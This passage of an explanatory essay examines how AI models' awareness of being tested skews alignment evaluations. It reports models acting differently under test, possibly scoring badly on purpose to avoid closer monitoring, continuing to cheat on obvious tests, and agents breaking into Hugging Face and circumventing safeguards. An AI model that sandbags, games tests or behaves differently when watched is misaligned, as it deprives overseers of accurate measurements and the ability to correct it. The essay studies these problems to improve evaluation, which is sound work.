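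Other figures show how often models think about tests unprompted, rather than what they can do when asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and voiced awareness of tests significantly more than earlier models did.

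Anthropic also reads a model's internal activations to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the latest figures, in which awareness of a test influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report in the system card whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

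Awareness of being tested can even make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than recognising that it was a test. Those that guessed the purpose correctly respected the warning 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The tests matched the real sessions only approximately, but the result means that nobody can correct for awareness just by assuming that models are a bit worse than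 they look.

Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested usually has little effect on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. When it suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse. But the company, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, explains that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Leike reports that removing one set of training data made Opus 4.5 both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If its good behaviour had been an act, one would expect it to become more misaligned as it became less aware.

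Models' awareness of being tested is a reason to discount recent improvements more heavily than early ones. It probably can't explain why the templates of 2023 stopped working, but it could explain much of a fall by half between two models from late 2026. Measurements of real use, like OpenAI's sample of sycophancy in ChatGPT, are much less vulnerable to this problem. Simulations built from real conversations are in between, because models can notice inconsistencies in the simulated parts, according to OpenAI.

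The same ability affects tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic warns that a model might deliberately score badly on such a test, perhaps to avoid closer monitoring (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

### Failures that never enter the record

Even if models could not tell when they were being tested, the record would contain only the failures that somebody noticed. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026 and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. A week earlier, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company was only just discovering the break-in. The statement concerned a different use of its models and may have been accurate, but it would have given anyone reading it that day too favourable an impression of how well OpenAI's safeguards were working.

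Two independent teams can estimate how many failures they have both missed. If one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the second team has found a quarter of what the first found. If it has also found a quarter of all failures, there are about 60. Together the teams know of 30, so about 30 are still undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy failures, which is likely when they use similar tools.

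Most of the figures on alignment also come from the company that made the model. Leike's main evidence of progress is an automated audit that Anthropic runs on its own models and uses to decide what to fix. He calls it the best measure available but admits it is very imperfect. Outsiders usually can't see a model's internal activations, so they can't check figures like the 43% for Mythos 5.2. Independent testers have limits too. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

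Developers also release new models faster than they find some failures. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 at intervals of 45 and 39 days, while OpenAI took about four months to trace the goblins. A fault that takes that long to find in one model may already be in the next. peralice published a post on how models often keep cheating when a test is obvious, and four days later Fable 5.2 became an exception.

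Newer models are also not always more capable than older ones. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is at most as capable overall as the older Fable 5. A difference between successive releases may therefore come from a repair, a change in ability or only a different product line. Researchers could separate these explanations if companies kept models available for testing after withdrawing them from sale.
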